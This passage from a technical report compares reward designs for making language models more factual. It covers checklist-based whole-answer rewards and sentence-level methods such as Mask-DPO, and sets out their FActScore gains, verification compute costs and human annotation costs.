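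Better whole-answer rewards can also produce gains as large as those from finer credit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO with rewards for whole answers. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question from the model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and saved the supported ones as a checklist. The reward combined coverage of this checklist, agreement with it, and a truthfulness score from a small model. On Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the FActScore on biographies from 46.8% to 61.2%, whereas GRPO with FActScore as the reward reached 54.8%. Changing what the reward measured therefore added 6.4 points, even though both rewards scored whole answers. Such rewards could be combined with finer credit, and Li and colleagues suggest sentence-level rewards as future work.

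No published experiment seems to test F-DPO against a sentence-level method. The F-DPO paper lists Mask-DPO in a table of features but compares results only with plain DPO and the untrained models. Direct tests of other whole-answer methods against finer-grained ones gave mixed results. The whole-answer method *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization* usually beat FactAlign, and FactTune roughly matched Mask-DPO on biographies, but BALTO beat whole-answer GRPO.

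### Weighing the gain against the cost

With automatic labels, the amount of extra work depends on what the developer would do otherwise. If a verifier already checks every claim to rank the answers, finer labels add almost no work, so even a one-point gain would justify them. The accuracy of the labels then matters more than the work needed to produce them.

The calculation changes if the alternative is a cheap reward that skips claim-by-claim search. Li and colleagues measured the average cost of checking one answer:

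| Reward | Time, one step after another | Time, steps in parallel | Searches | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 s | 10.6 s | 52 | about 56,000 |
| VeriScore | 235 s | 10.9 s | 33 | about 335,000 |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 57 s | 2.0 s | 0 | about 1,500 |

(The search and token counts differ slightly between the two timings.)

Checking Mask-DPO's roughly 257,000 sampled answers with VeriScore would require about 86 billion input tokens, compared with about 0.4 billion for the checklist reward. The checklist takes about 20 hours to prepare, but developers can reuse it in later training runs. Where suitable reference documents exist, a small annotator such as ANAH-v2 can label sentences with less compute.

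With human labels, whether marking errors is cheaper than collecting more comparisons depends on how carefully annotators compare answers. Suppose masking with human labels helped as much as tripling the number of questions, as masking did in Mask-DPO on ANAH-v2's measure, and people labelled only the two answers in each training pair. At $4 per answer, marking the errors in 2,682 pairs would cost about $21,500. Comparing the answers in 8,046 pairs would cost about $16,100 at $2 per quick comparison, or $64,400 if annotators checked both answers properly. Marking would cost a third more than quick comparisons and a third as much as careful ones. If masking helps less than tripling the data, as the smaller gain on FActScore suggests, quick comparisons look better.

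As models improve, errors become rarer and finding each one by hand costs more, but whole-answer labels also become less informative. Finer human labels are therefore most expensive when they would add the most, which favours using a verifier for most sentences and paying people to check the ones it rejects.
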